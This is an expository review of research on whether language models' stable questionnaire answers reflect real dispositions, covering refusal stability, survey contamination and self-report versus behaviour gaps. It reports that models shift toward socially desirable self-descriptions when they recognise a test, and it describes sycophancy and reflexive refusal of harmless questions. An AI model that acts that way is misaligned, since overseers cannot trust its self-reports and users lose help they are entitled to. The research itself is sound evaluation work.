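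The researchers gave six models a published survey on water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would raise its taxes each year for five years. Each policy paired one of three improvements with one of three regions. The first improvement raised water quality everywhere by one level on a six-level scale. The second brought all areas up to at least Level 3, and the third brought them up to at least Level 2, which is cleaner. The regions were the household's own watershed, a watershed of the same size elsewhere, and the whole study region, which included the home and was about 25 times the size of either watershed.

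Alexander and Kling tried ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000, with ten independent votes for every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes. They defined a model's estimate of what the policy was worth as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were "yes".

The price test checks whether "yes" votes become rarer as the tax rises. In the first round, which covered the two single watersheds at an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" in all 600 draws, even at $3,000 a year. At that price, GPT-4o mini still voted "yes" 87% of the time, while the share fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

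The scope tests ask whether a policy that delivers more is worth at least as much:

- Reaching Level 2 everywhere includes everything that reaching Level 3 does, so it should never be worth less. The only violation came from Haiku at the lowest income and was within the range of chance.
- A watershed without the home in it should be worth less than the household's own. This held in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score.
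- The whole region should be worth at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o got this wrong in five of eight comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra never did.

A final test checks whether the value rises with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons. So the two newest models passed every test of economic theory that could be scored. Alexander and Kling left a comparison unscored if a model still favored both policies at $3,000. That rule is reasonable, but it means a model that always votes "yes" can't fail a scope or income test. The price test has to come first, because without it Haiku would seem to have failed almost no tests.

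Selecting these votes by stability would keep the wrong ones. A model with a limit somewhere between $1,000 and $1,500 will be least stable near that limit, so a stability filter would remove the votes that show where the limit is and keep all of Haiku's.

Open-ended questions gave different results. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models to name the highest acceptable tax for a household with an income of $100,000. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy, yet it had recommended that a household with a lower income pay $3,000. The open answers did have an upper limit, but they weren't dependable either, since letting Haiku reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

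It is still unclear why Haiku kept voting "yes". The prompt always listed "No" first, and the researchers have not yet swapped the order, so Haiku may have preferred the second option or the word itself. But a purely mechanical habit doesn't explain everything, because Haiku must have voted "no" fairly often at the lowest income for its one scope violation to be scored. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o supported their own watershed at almost any price but were more selective about the one elsewhere, so their default depended on what the policy offered.

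Passing the tests doesn't make an answer right either. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's average estimates were about four times those from the human survey, and Terra's were about six times. Alexander and Kling warn that "Consistency is not accuracy" and point out that a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, would also pass.

### Defaults that models share

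Many models have the same defaults, so agreement between them may not support an answer. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each and with the usual randomness on. "Serendipity" made up 41% of the answers. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 94% of the time. In other languages, they settled on different words, including "sun" in Russian and "cat" in Japanese. A liking for the idea of serendipity should have shown up in those languages too, so the English result looks more like a habit tied to the prompt.

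Shared defaults also affect simple judgments. In another study, Parikh used 20 decisions with two defensible options, such as renting or buying a home, and asked 45 models to say "yes" or "no" to one of them. Adding "right?" to the end of the sentence tended to make older models agree more and newer ones less, with changes ranging from +32 to −32 percentage points. When the sentence ended with "maybe?" instead, all 45 models agreed more often than they did with a neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. As Parikh notes, "maybe" also weakens the claim, so agreeing with it more often isn't necessarily inconsistent. But an evaluator who always used one of these endings could get stable scores that partly measured the effect of the ending.

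Researchers can deliberately train a default into a model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on CDEval's two-option questions, always rewarding the same end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism. Early in training, the models chose that end on nearly all unseen questions, including those about work and family, subjects absent from the training. The models also leaned that way when answering in their own words. The researchers call this *default collapse*.

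Dierking and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so the models were following the content rather than showing a response bias. This default lean also carried over to new subjects and another format, so an evaluator would be right to report it as a disposition. But the models became worse at answering from the opposite point of view when a prompt explicitly told them to. A stability score would have kept rising as that ability declined. The experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal, and the researchers don't present them as a description of deployed models.

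### When refusal is what the test measures

In a safety test, though, the evaluator often wants to know only whether the model refuses, so a consistent refusal is a valid finding even if no opinion lies behind it. Someone who asks for help with a weapon and is always refused goes without that help, whether the model judged the request harmful or just reacted to the word "bomb". Safety benchmarks therefore report the refusal rate as a main result, as Kashif and colleagues note.

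When requests are dangerous, stable refusal matters for its own sake. If a model refuses such a request 90% of the time, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming independent attempts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that such variation is common in small models. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds per temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced more than one of three outcomes (refusal, partial help or full compliance).

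The variation was concentrated in unclear cases. Over the 20 runs, the consistency ratio averaged 0.99 for prompts about self-harm but 0.57 for requests for copyrighted text. Some of the flips came from how the replies were classified. A language model did the classifying, and two such judges agreed on 89% of replies, so a borderline reply could change category without any real change in behavior. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped.

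A high refusal rate can mislead if the test contains only harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would get full marks. In tests of opinions, a refusal shows only how the model handles the subject.

### Considered refusal or reflex?

Evaluators can test whether a refusal is considered or reflexive. A considered refusal depends on features of the request that could justify declining, while a reflexive one depends on a surface cue or appears whatever the request is. Repeating the request can't distinguish the two, so evaluators have to vary it.

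Evaluators can compare a refusal with the model's response to a harmless question in the same form. Gemma 4 refused all 900 of Timoneda's requests for a view on abortion. When he asked about pineapple on pizza, it took a position in at least 121 of 150 conversations in which the user had first stated a preference or said they had none. The model could give an opinion in this format, so something about abortion led it to refuse. But when users asked about pizza without any lead-in, Gemma declined 97% of the time. That figure is uncertain because the judges often disagreed about those replies. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who asks only questions without a lead-in may mistake a general habit of declining for caution about a subject.

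The opposite check is to change something that shouldn't matter. Llama fails this check because it treats Americans and North Koreans differently. The same check works for wording. Larsen found that outcomes were slightly more stable for prompts containing words such as "hack" or "kill" (a correlation of 0.18). These requests may have been more clearly harmful, or the models may have reacted to the words themselves. Asking how to kill a frozen computer program, a harmless request that contains one of these words, would help to tell which.

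To test whether a neutral answer hides a lean, an evaluator can ask the same questions again without the neutral option, using both answer orders and several wordings. If the forced answers vary, "it depends" was probably accurate. If they consistently favor one side, the neutral answer may have hidden a lean. GPT-4 Turbo gave only nine answers on abortion, all at the pro-choice extreme. This suggests a lean, but the answers could have come from as few as two of the survey's 20 questions.

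Finally, a model may fail to give an answer because it can't or because it won't. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues described a point of view to the model, showed it two replies and asked which one expressed that view. A model that picks the right reply but won't give it when told to adopt the view is declining, while one that can't pick it can no longer identify what the view implies. In their fine-tuned models, most failures were due to this inability, and only a small share were refusals. Further training on recognition questions alone raised Llama's ability to follow either view from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed largely the same.

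## Can a stable answer be a memorized or rehearsed one?

Most questionnaires that evaluators give to language models are public, and so are their scoring rules. A model may therefore give consistent answers because of what it has learned about a test or about how to describe itself.

If a published questionnaire was in a model's training text, perhaps with typical answers beside the items, the model may recall it and give the same reply to the familiar wording on every run. This stability should weaken when an evaluator rewords the items.

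A model may also recognize that it is taking a test, or which trait an item measures, without having seen the item before. For example, "I am always polite" is plainly about good manners. If the model then gives the answer that makes the best impression, its answers will agree across items and paraphrases, because rewording rarely hides what a question is about.

Finally, the model may repeat a self-description it learned in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. That would make its answers steady in any format that asks the model about itself. The description may match the model's behavior, but steady answers don't show that it does.

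### What models know about four questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on their knowledge of four questionnaires. These were the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which covers Schwartz's ten values, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. There were five tasks:

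| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | – |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.33 for guessing |
| Say how many points each answer earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 to 1.94 for guessing |
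| Pick the answer that gives a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17 for guessing |

Only the first two tasks depend much on remembering the wording. On average, the models' attempts to write out an item were no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 remembered much more, including 84% of the keywords in the BFI-44. But some keywords are easy to guess from the rest of the item. PVQ-40 items usually say the same thing in two ways, and even low-ranked models found about 41% of their keywords, compared with 16% on the BFI-44.

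A model can score high on the other three tasks without remembering the questionnaire. Anyone who knows what neuroticism means can tell that "worries a lot" is a sign of it and that strong agreement should earn the most points. Han and colleagues count all five results as signs of contamination, but the term usually means only that test material leaked into training data. The last task does show that many models can steer a score when told to.

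None of the tasks had a model fill in a questionnaire as itself. The study therefore doesn't show whether or how contamination changes ordinary scores, which Han and colleagues leave to future work. Meyer and colleagues found a possible sign of an effect. Their models had less response bias on personality instruments (0.30) than on risk instruments (0.51), and they suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests.

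### Answers that improve as the questions add up

The effect of recognition on ordinary scores is better documented. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to now-dated models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They put one to 20 questions in each prompt and started a new session for every batch.

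GPT-4 described itself more favorably when it was given more questions at once. On a five-point scale, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 with one question to 4.20 with 20, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores shifted toward the socially desirable end by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

Recognizing the survey is a likely cause of the shift in answers. When given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so only 45% of the time, and its answers shifted less than half as far as GPT-4's. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions, even when the prompt contained only one.

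Response bias can't explain most of this shift. When every item was reversed, GPT-4's scores still moved toward the desirable end, by 0.54 standard deviations. If GPT-4 had simply become more inclined to agree, the reversal should have pushed most traits toward the undesirable end.

The usual stability checks would not have revealed the problem. The shift persisted when Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items, shuffled them or changed the temperature, and alpha for the whole questionnaire was above 0.93. An evaluator who always asked 20 questions at a time would have found a steady profile more than a standard deviation away from the one obtained with single questions.

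It isn't clear which profile is more accurate. GPT-4's averages for single questions ranged from 2.87 to 3.64, fairly close to the midpoint of 3, so these answers may have been noncommittal rather than candid.

### Choosing between equally attractive statements

An evaluator can also accept that models will recognize the test, and offer them answers that look equally desirable. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, using *desirability-matched forced choice*. The model compares two statements that measure different traits but sound equally good or equally bad, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", so trying to make a good impression doesn't help the model choose.

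To measure desirability, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 published personality statements on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), 30 times each, and averaged the ratings. As a check, both models rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and the correlation with the human averages was .95. An optimization program then selected 30 pairs of statements whose ratings differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most.

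Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented characters, each with a Big Five profile that the researchers set in advance and described in the prompt. Each model rated the 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale. It also chose which statement in each pair fitted the character better and rated how much better. Each model did both tasks twice, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression.

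Simply counting which statements a model preferred would give every character the same total across the traits. Okada and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that treats each answer as the difference between how well the two statements fit. For each trait, they then calculated:

distortion = average shift toward the desirable end ÷ standard deviation of the shift across characters

The shift was statistically significant in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ratings, but in only four with matched pairs. The pairs recovered the characters' intended profiles somewhat less well than the ratings did, but the correlations mostly stayed at or above .50, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable.

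The comparison is uneven because the models gave 60 ratings but judged only 30 pairs. Having fewer answers puts the pairs at a disadvantage in recovering profiles. It may also make their distortion look smaller, because noise in the scores increases the standard deviation in the formula's denominator. But noise alone probably doesn't explain such a large reduction, because the pairs still recovered the profiles well.

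The experiment shows that matched pairs resist deliberate faking by a model playing a character, but not how much desirability affects a model's answers when it speaks for itself. Okada and colleagues suggest that ratings may be better for recovering a character's profile under honest conditions, and matched pairs for audits in which a model may present itself favorably.

Matched pairs might also score worse if formats are compared on stability. When one answer is obviously more desirable, a model can choose it every time, and matching the answers on desirability removes that reason for consistency. Each model answered each version only once per character, so the study can't show whether this happens.

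### When people remember their answers

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they measure retest reliability by asking people the same question twice. They assume that people work out their answer afresh each time. If people instead remember their first answer and repeat it, they also repeat any random error in it, and that error is counted as part of the true score.

Suppose that respondents' first and second answers would correlate at .60 if nobody remembered their first answer. If a random 30% of respondents instead repeat their first answer from memory, the correlation rises to .72 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6), but the validity of the first answers doesn't change.

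It is unclear how common this is. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (2023) warns that measurement error can result if people recognize repeated questions and remember their earlier responses. *How Long Do Participants Remember What They Said?* concludes, more reassuringly, that people do not remember what they previously said. In that study, 554 participants tried to recall their answers to six questions, at intervals from immediately afterwards to more than two months later.

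A language model in a new session has no access to its earlier answers, so it can't repeat them from memory when retested. But whatever it learned about the questionnaire in training is available in every session. Waiting between tests gives people time to forget but doesn't change what a model learned, so an evaluator who wants to reduce the influence of training has to change the questions.

### Familiar or reworded items?

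Psychologists have spent decades collecting evidence on what people's answers to established items mean, and that evidence doesn't automatically carry over to new wording. Rewording items to reduce the risk of recall therefore gives up their validation, and it may also make answers less stable. Choosing items by stability favors the familiar ones, even if models answer them consistently only because they already know the items.

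In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in eight open-weight models. They first checked how well seven of the models could tell which trait or value an item measured. Average F1 was 0.69 to 0.83 for established questionnaires, but 0.09 for a set of realistic replies to users' questions, which earlier research had linked to the same traits and values through ratings by 681 people.

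The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make the trait less obvious. For example, "worries a lot" became a description of someone who lies awake thinking about what could go wrong at tomorrow's appointments. They measured consistency as the share of the variation in a model's item scores that the intended traits explained. They also ranked the traits by these scores and compared the ranking with one based on how probable the model found the realistic replies:

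| | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, reworded | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Consistency expected by chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation with reply probabilities | .26 | .46 | .31 | .42 |

Models answered the reworded items less consistently, but their answers agreed better with a measure that is closer to how people use the models. One would expect this if some of the original consistency came from recognizing the trait. The evidence is stronger for the BFI-44, where consistency fell in all eight models, than for the PVQ-40, where it fell in five. The correlations also call for caution, because swapping two traits in a ranking of only five can change a correlation a lot.

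Rewording changed more than the clues. Many of the new items describe one specific action. For example, "Has few artistic interests" became walking past the gallery to get to the food court, which a hungry art lover might also do. Answers to such items depend more on the situation, so their consistency could fall even if recognition had no effect. Other new items are harder for a model to answer about itself because they involve laundry or sleeping before an exam.

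Human answers to the new items would help separate these explanations. If people's consistency fell as much as the models' did, the items would probably be responsible. Song and colleagues checked the rewording with language models and text-similarity software and found that the traits were harder to identify, though far from hidden. Average F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40.

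Profiles from the original and reworded items correlated at .65 for the BFI-44 and .72 for the PVQ-40. An evaluator who switches to the new items therefore can't use the two sets of scores interchangeably or compare the new ones with published human averages. Matched pairs are a partial compromise. They keep the published statements, but people's ratings of single statements don't validate scores from comparisons between statements.

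### Steadiness from training

Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after post-training. Consistency on the original PVQ-40 items rose in all four, from an average of 0.42 to 0.61, but it stayed at about 0.45 on the reworded items. Scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the questionnaires' five- and six-point scales.

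These results fit the idea that post-training teaches a model a self-description, which it applies when it recognizes what an item is about. But four models are too few to establish this, and consistency on the BFI-44 did not follow the same pattern.

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence, in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, that training can make answers steadier without making them more accurate. They fine-tuned small or older models, including Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5, on personal essays whose writers were classed as high or low on each Big Five trait. They also trained some versions on about half of a personality questionnaire, with answers that matched the writer's profile.

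The spread of questionnaire answers fell by about 15% to 33%, which Rajput and colleagues interpret as greater reliability. But no version of the models fully reproduced more than three of the 32 intended personalities, which cover every combination of high and low scores on five traits. Guessing would get one right on average, and Gemma 7B got three without any fine-tuning.

Requiring all five traits to be correct is a strict test. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce only about 2.5 of the 32 combinations, so the models may have learned something about individual traits. The gain in reliability is also doubtful. Rajput and colleagues say they calculated the spread across the 32 personality types, which should produce different answers. Part of the reduction may therefore have come from the fine-tuned models answering more alike whichever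 personality the prompt assigned.

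## Do stable answers predict what models do elsewhere?

A model's consistent answers would be better evidence of a disposition if they predicted its behavior in other situations. Several groups of researchers have tested this by giving models a questionnaire and a separate task, then comparing the results. The questionnaire scores were often stable but usually predicted behavior on the task poorly. When different formats agreed, they were mostly about the same responses or the same specific behavior.

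### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues paired each of their three tests with a task people might give a chatbot. For sexism, 17 models wrote reference letters, and the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighborhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored a value such as care or authority.

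Answers were reasonably stable in two of three checks. When the researchers reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as people did, although the two smallest Gemma 3 models did so less often on the racism test. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

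The test scores were also related to each other much as they are in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of .47). Models that gave more weight to authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure but in need of protection (.43), and those that gave more weight to fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). With 17 models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, and none of the three does, so this support is weak.

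None of the tests was a useful guide to how models behaved on the matching task. For morality, the correlations were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism, they were negative, so the models with the lowest test scores tended to show the most bias in their letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but to show a larger racial gap in their housing advice.

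Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. That would explain why the scores don't predict the behavior. The negative correlation for racism may also be due to model size. Larger models may be better at recognizing a loaded statement, which would lower their test scores, and may know more about which neighborhoods are wealthy, which would widen the gap in their recommendations.

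The tasks have weaknesses too. In people, the kind of sexism that this test measures goes with harsher judgments of female job applicants, which is different from calling a woman "warm" in an otherwise glowing letter. A model that writes stereotyped letters could therefore still have a low sexism score that is accurate in one sense, though an evaluator would be wrong to take that score as a sign of unbiased writing.

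### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

These tests may fail because psychologists wrote them for people. To find out, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 new items for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The items describe things language models do, such as adding context nobody asked for or declining ambiguous requests. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation.

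Contreras then looked for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together across models. He kept 100 statements in five scales:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and urging caution.
- Boldness: giving original, confident and opinionated answers.
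- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue.

These scales are excellent by the usual standards. Alpha was at least .93 for each one, and the models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or higher with their scores from the last 15. Stable response bias may have raised these figures a little, since the boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed statements.

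For the behavioral side, every model answered 20 everyday requests five times each, for a total of 2,500 replies. The requests gave models a chance to show the five tendencies without requiring them. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all of them, except those by models from their own developers. Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and compared them with its self-descriptions:

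| Scale | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-description and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .51 | – | – |

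People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

The human ratings contain random error, which pulls every correlation toward zero. The last column corrects for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

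corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of self-description × reliability of ratings)

Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. For responsiveness, the formula gives .18 ÷ √(.99 × .47) = .26. Across the five scales, it multiplies the observed correlation by 1.3 to 1.8. This raises a correlation of .40 substantially, but it leaves one near zero still near zero and makes a negative one more negative. Noisy ratings therefore can't explain the results for most of the scales. Guardedness is the clearest case because its human ratings were the most reliable of the five.

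The estimates for individual scales are imprecise because the study covers only 25 models. Some of these share a developer and training methods, so they provide less information than 25 unrelated models would. For responsiveness and boldness, the 95% confidence intervals extend to .46 and .47, or about .67 after the same correction, so a substantial link is still possible on those two scales. For guardedness, the upper limit is .16, or about .21 after correction. The average across the scales is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18.

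Verbosity is a tentative exception. Its interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. With 25, the chance of detecting it is only about even. But when he analyzed each of the 20 requests separately, verbosity was the only scale with a reliably positive link (.22 on average). Models that described themselves as verbose didn't write noticeably more words (.12) but made somewhat more offers to continue (.35), so their self-descriptions may reflect such extras more than length.

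The choice of judge also matters. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. An evaluator who used only model judges would have concluded that the scale worked well. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but Contreras did not correct for the number of scales tested, so it may not hold up. The correlation with the model judges' ratings remained after he controlled for the length and formatting of the replies. He suggests that the model judges and the models being tested may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

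The scores didn't even predict answers in another part of the same questionnaire. The models' rankings on scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on statements about the same tendency, with an average correlation of −.067. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so some of the mismatch may be noise. Still, the models reported what they would typically do in both formats, and alpha didn't indicate that their answers would differ so much.

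### Asking about a specific behavior

The links may also be weak because the questions are too general. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first showed that a model's answers to a standard personality test can be stable yet poorly predict its behavior on other tasks. They compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, which cut the variability of Big Five scores by 40% and of self-regulation scores by 45%. They then gave 12 tuned models tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, against 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82%.

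To get the results for individual models, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues changed the system prompt, the temperature or the random seed and checked whether a model's self-description and behavior varied together. Instruction tuning makes the self-description vary less, so there is less variation to predict behavior from. This test can't show whether a model that calls itself more agreeable than other models is also more sycophantic.

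A second experiment avoids part of this problem by deliberately producing large differences. When the researchers told models to adopt an agreeable character, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Telling models to be more self-controlled likewise changed their questionnaire answers but didn't reliably change how many risks they took.

Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior at more than about .20. People's stated intentions for a specific task correlate with their behavior at about .47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They tested each model under 54 conditions that varied the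 temperature, seed, system prompt and the policy the model had to evaluate, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was .40 for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking together, while the best Big Five trait reached only about .07 on any of them. Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the task to a new conversation, where the model could no longer see its earlier answers:

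| Behavior | Consistency of self-report between the two setups | Consistency of behavior between the two setups | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .81 | .45 | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .59 | −.02 | .47 | −.07 |
| Implicit bias | .52 | .98 | −.59 | −.66 |
| Risk-taking | .23 | .41 | .22 | .12 |

The sycophancy results show most directly that a fairly steady self-report can fail to predict behavior. Models described themselves similarly in both setups, but their behavior matched those descriptions only while the descriptions were still in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that answering the questions influenced the behavior, with models tending to adopt a policy they were asked to evaluate.

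In the implicit bias task, models paired names and other words for social groups with attributes such as "good" and "bad". Conditions in which a model reported a stronger intention to be unbiased produced more stereotyped pairings, and this held in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected such a reversal from research on people who try hard to suppress a bias. The self-report did carry information about behavior, but an evaluator who took it at face value would have wrongly expected less stereotyping.

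Much of the link remained in a new conversation for honesty, which the researchers measured by the confidence models state in their factual answers. But across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link. The link for Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14. Answers to a specific question can therefore predict behavior much better than answers to a broad one, but a good result in one conversation is not enough to show that they do.

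### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

The best evidence of agreement between formats comes from Chetvergov and colleagues, who asked 35 model configurations about the same 5,144 situations in each format. The situations came from four collections covering long social situations, everyday dilemmas, short moral choices, and conflicts over AI policy and deployment. For each pair of ready-made responses, the researchers checked whether a model chose the one it had earlier rated higher, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

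Eighteen configurations, mostly base models, gave too few usable answers for this comparison. Of the other 17, ten met all the researchers' criteria. These ten typically chose their higher-rated response 73% of the time, with a range of 67% to 86%, counting ties as half. The remaining seven also had results that were positive in all four collections and statistically significant after correction, so the criterion they missed must have been the required number of usable answers. Ratings and choices do have something in common, although about a quarter of the choices go against the ratings.

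Models' free answers are also linked to their choices. Chetvergov and colleagues later asked the models to choose between their own free answers and the ready-made responses, showing each pair in both orders. They scored each comparison as +1 if the model picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the other response both times and 0 if it switched. All 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test preferred their own answers, with a median score of .79.

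This consistency may have causes other than values. A model's own answer fits the question it was asked and may be longer or better written than a ready-made option. It may also be the kind of text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Comparing a model's own answer with another model's free-form answer to the same situation would help separate these explanations.

Agreement was weaker when the researchers turned the answers into a ranking of Schwartz's ten values. The median correlation was .73 between ratings and choices, .50 between choices and free answers, and .43 between ratings and free answers. The correlation between ratings and free answers ranged from −.48 to .66 across configurations, while the correlation between choices and free answers was positive in every configuration with enough data.

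Shared material probably raises the figure of .73. The rating and choice profiles use the same ready-made responses, with the same value labels from an automatic scorer. If the scorer labels a response wrongly, the error enters both profiles and makes them more alike. Free answers are labeled separately, so their labeling errors are mostly different, which may explain some of the drop to .43.

Chetvergov and colleagues keep the profiles separate partly because an average would hide which task had produced which value. The profiles also fell short of the requirement that at least 80% of the material in each collection have usable value labels. The researchers' main scorer found no value in almost half of the free answers. They therefore lack evidence that the profiles match, but they do not treat this as evidence that the profiles differ.

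Even more caution is needed with the near-zero median correlation that Didenko and colleagues cite between questionnaire ratings and free text. Correlations ranged from −.18 to .46 across configurations, and Chetvergov and colleagues themselves say the low median is to be expected because both the questions and the format differed.

Their published averages suggest that changing the questions may matter more than switching from ratings to free text. Models gave ratings in both the questionnaire and the situations, yet the two average rankings correlate at only about .10. Conformity came ninth in the questionnaire and first in the situation ratings. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover somewhat different sets of configurations.

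### Are chat replies too narrow a criterion?

A weak correlation between a questionnaire and behavior can result from problems with either measure. Such correlations are common in research on people. According to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), people's self-reports and behavioral measures of the same trait correlate at only about 0 to .20. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which self-reported self-control had an average correlation of .10 with performance on laboratory tasks. Contreras's average of .09 looks normal next to these figures.

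In people, behavioral tasks are often weaker measures than questionnaires. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* reports a study of about 1,500 people in which risk-taking tasks were less reliable than questionnaires and less closely related to how often people took risks in daily life. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires also predicted school outcomes better than a task did. One likely reason is that people describe their typical behavior in a questionnaire, while a task records a single occasion.

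This defense works less well for Contreras's questionnaire, because his behavioral measure combines replies to many requests and he corrected for the unreliability of the ratings. A closer human comparison is the agreement between people's self-descriptions and other people's descriptions of them, which was about .55 for the spouses in the study that McCrae and Mõttus cite. Spouses have years of shared experience, so it would be unfair to expect as much agreement from strangers who read a few replies. But those strangers agreed fairly well with the model judges, and the self-descriptions agreed with neither, except on responsiveness.

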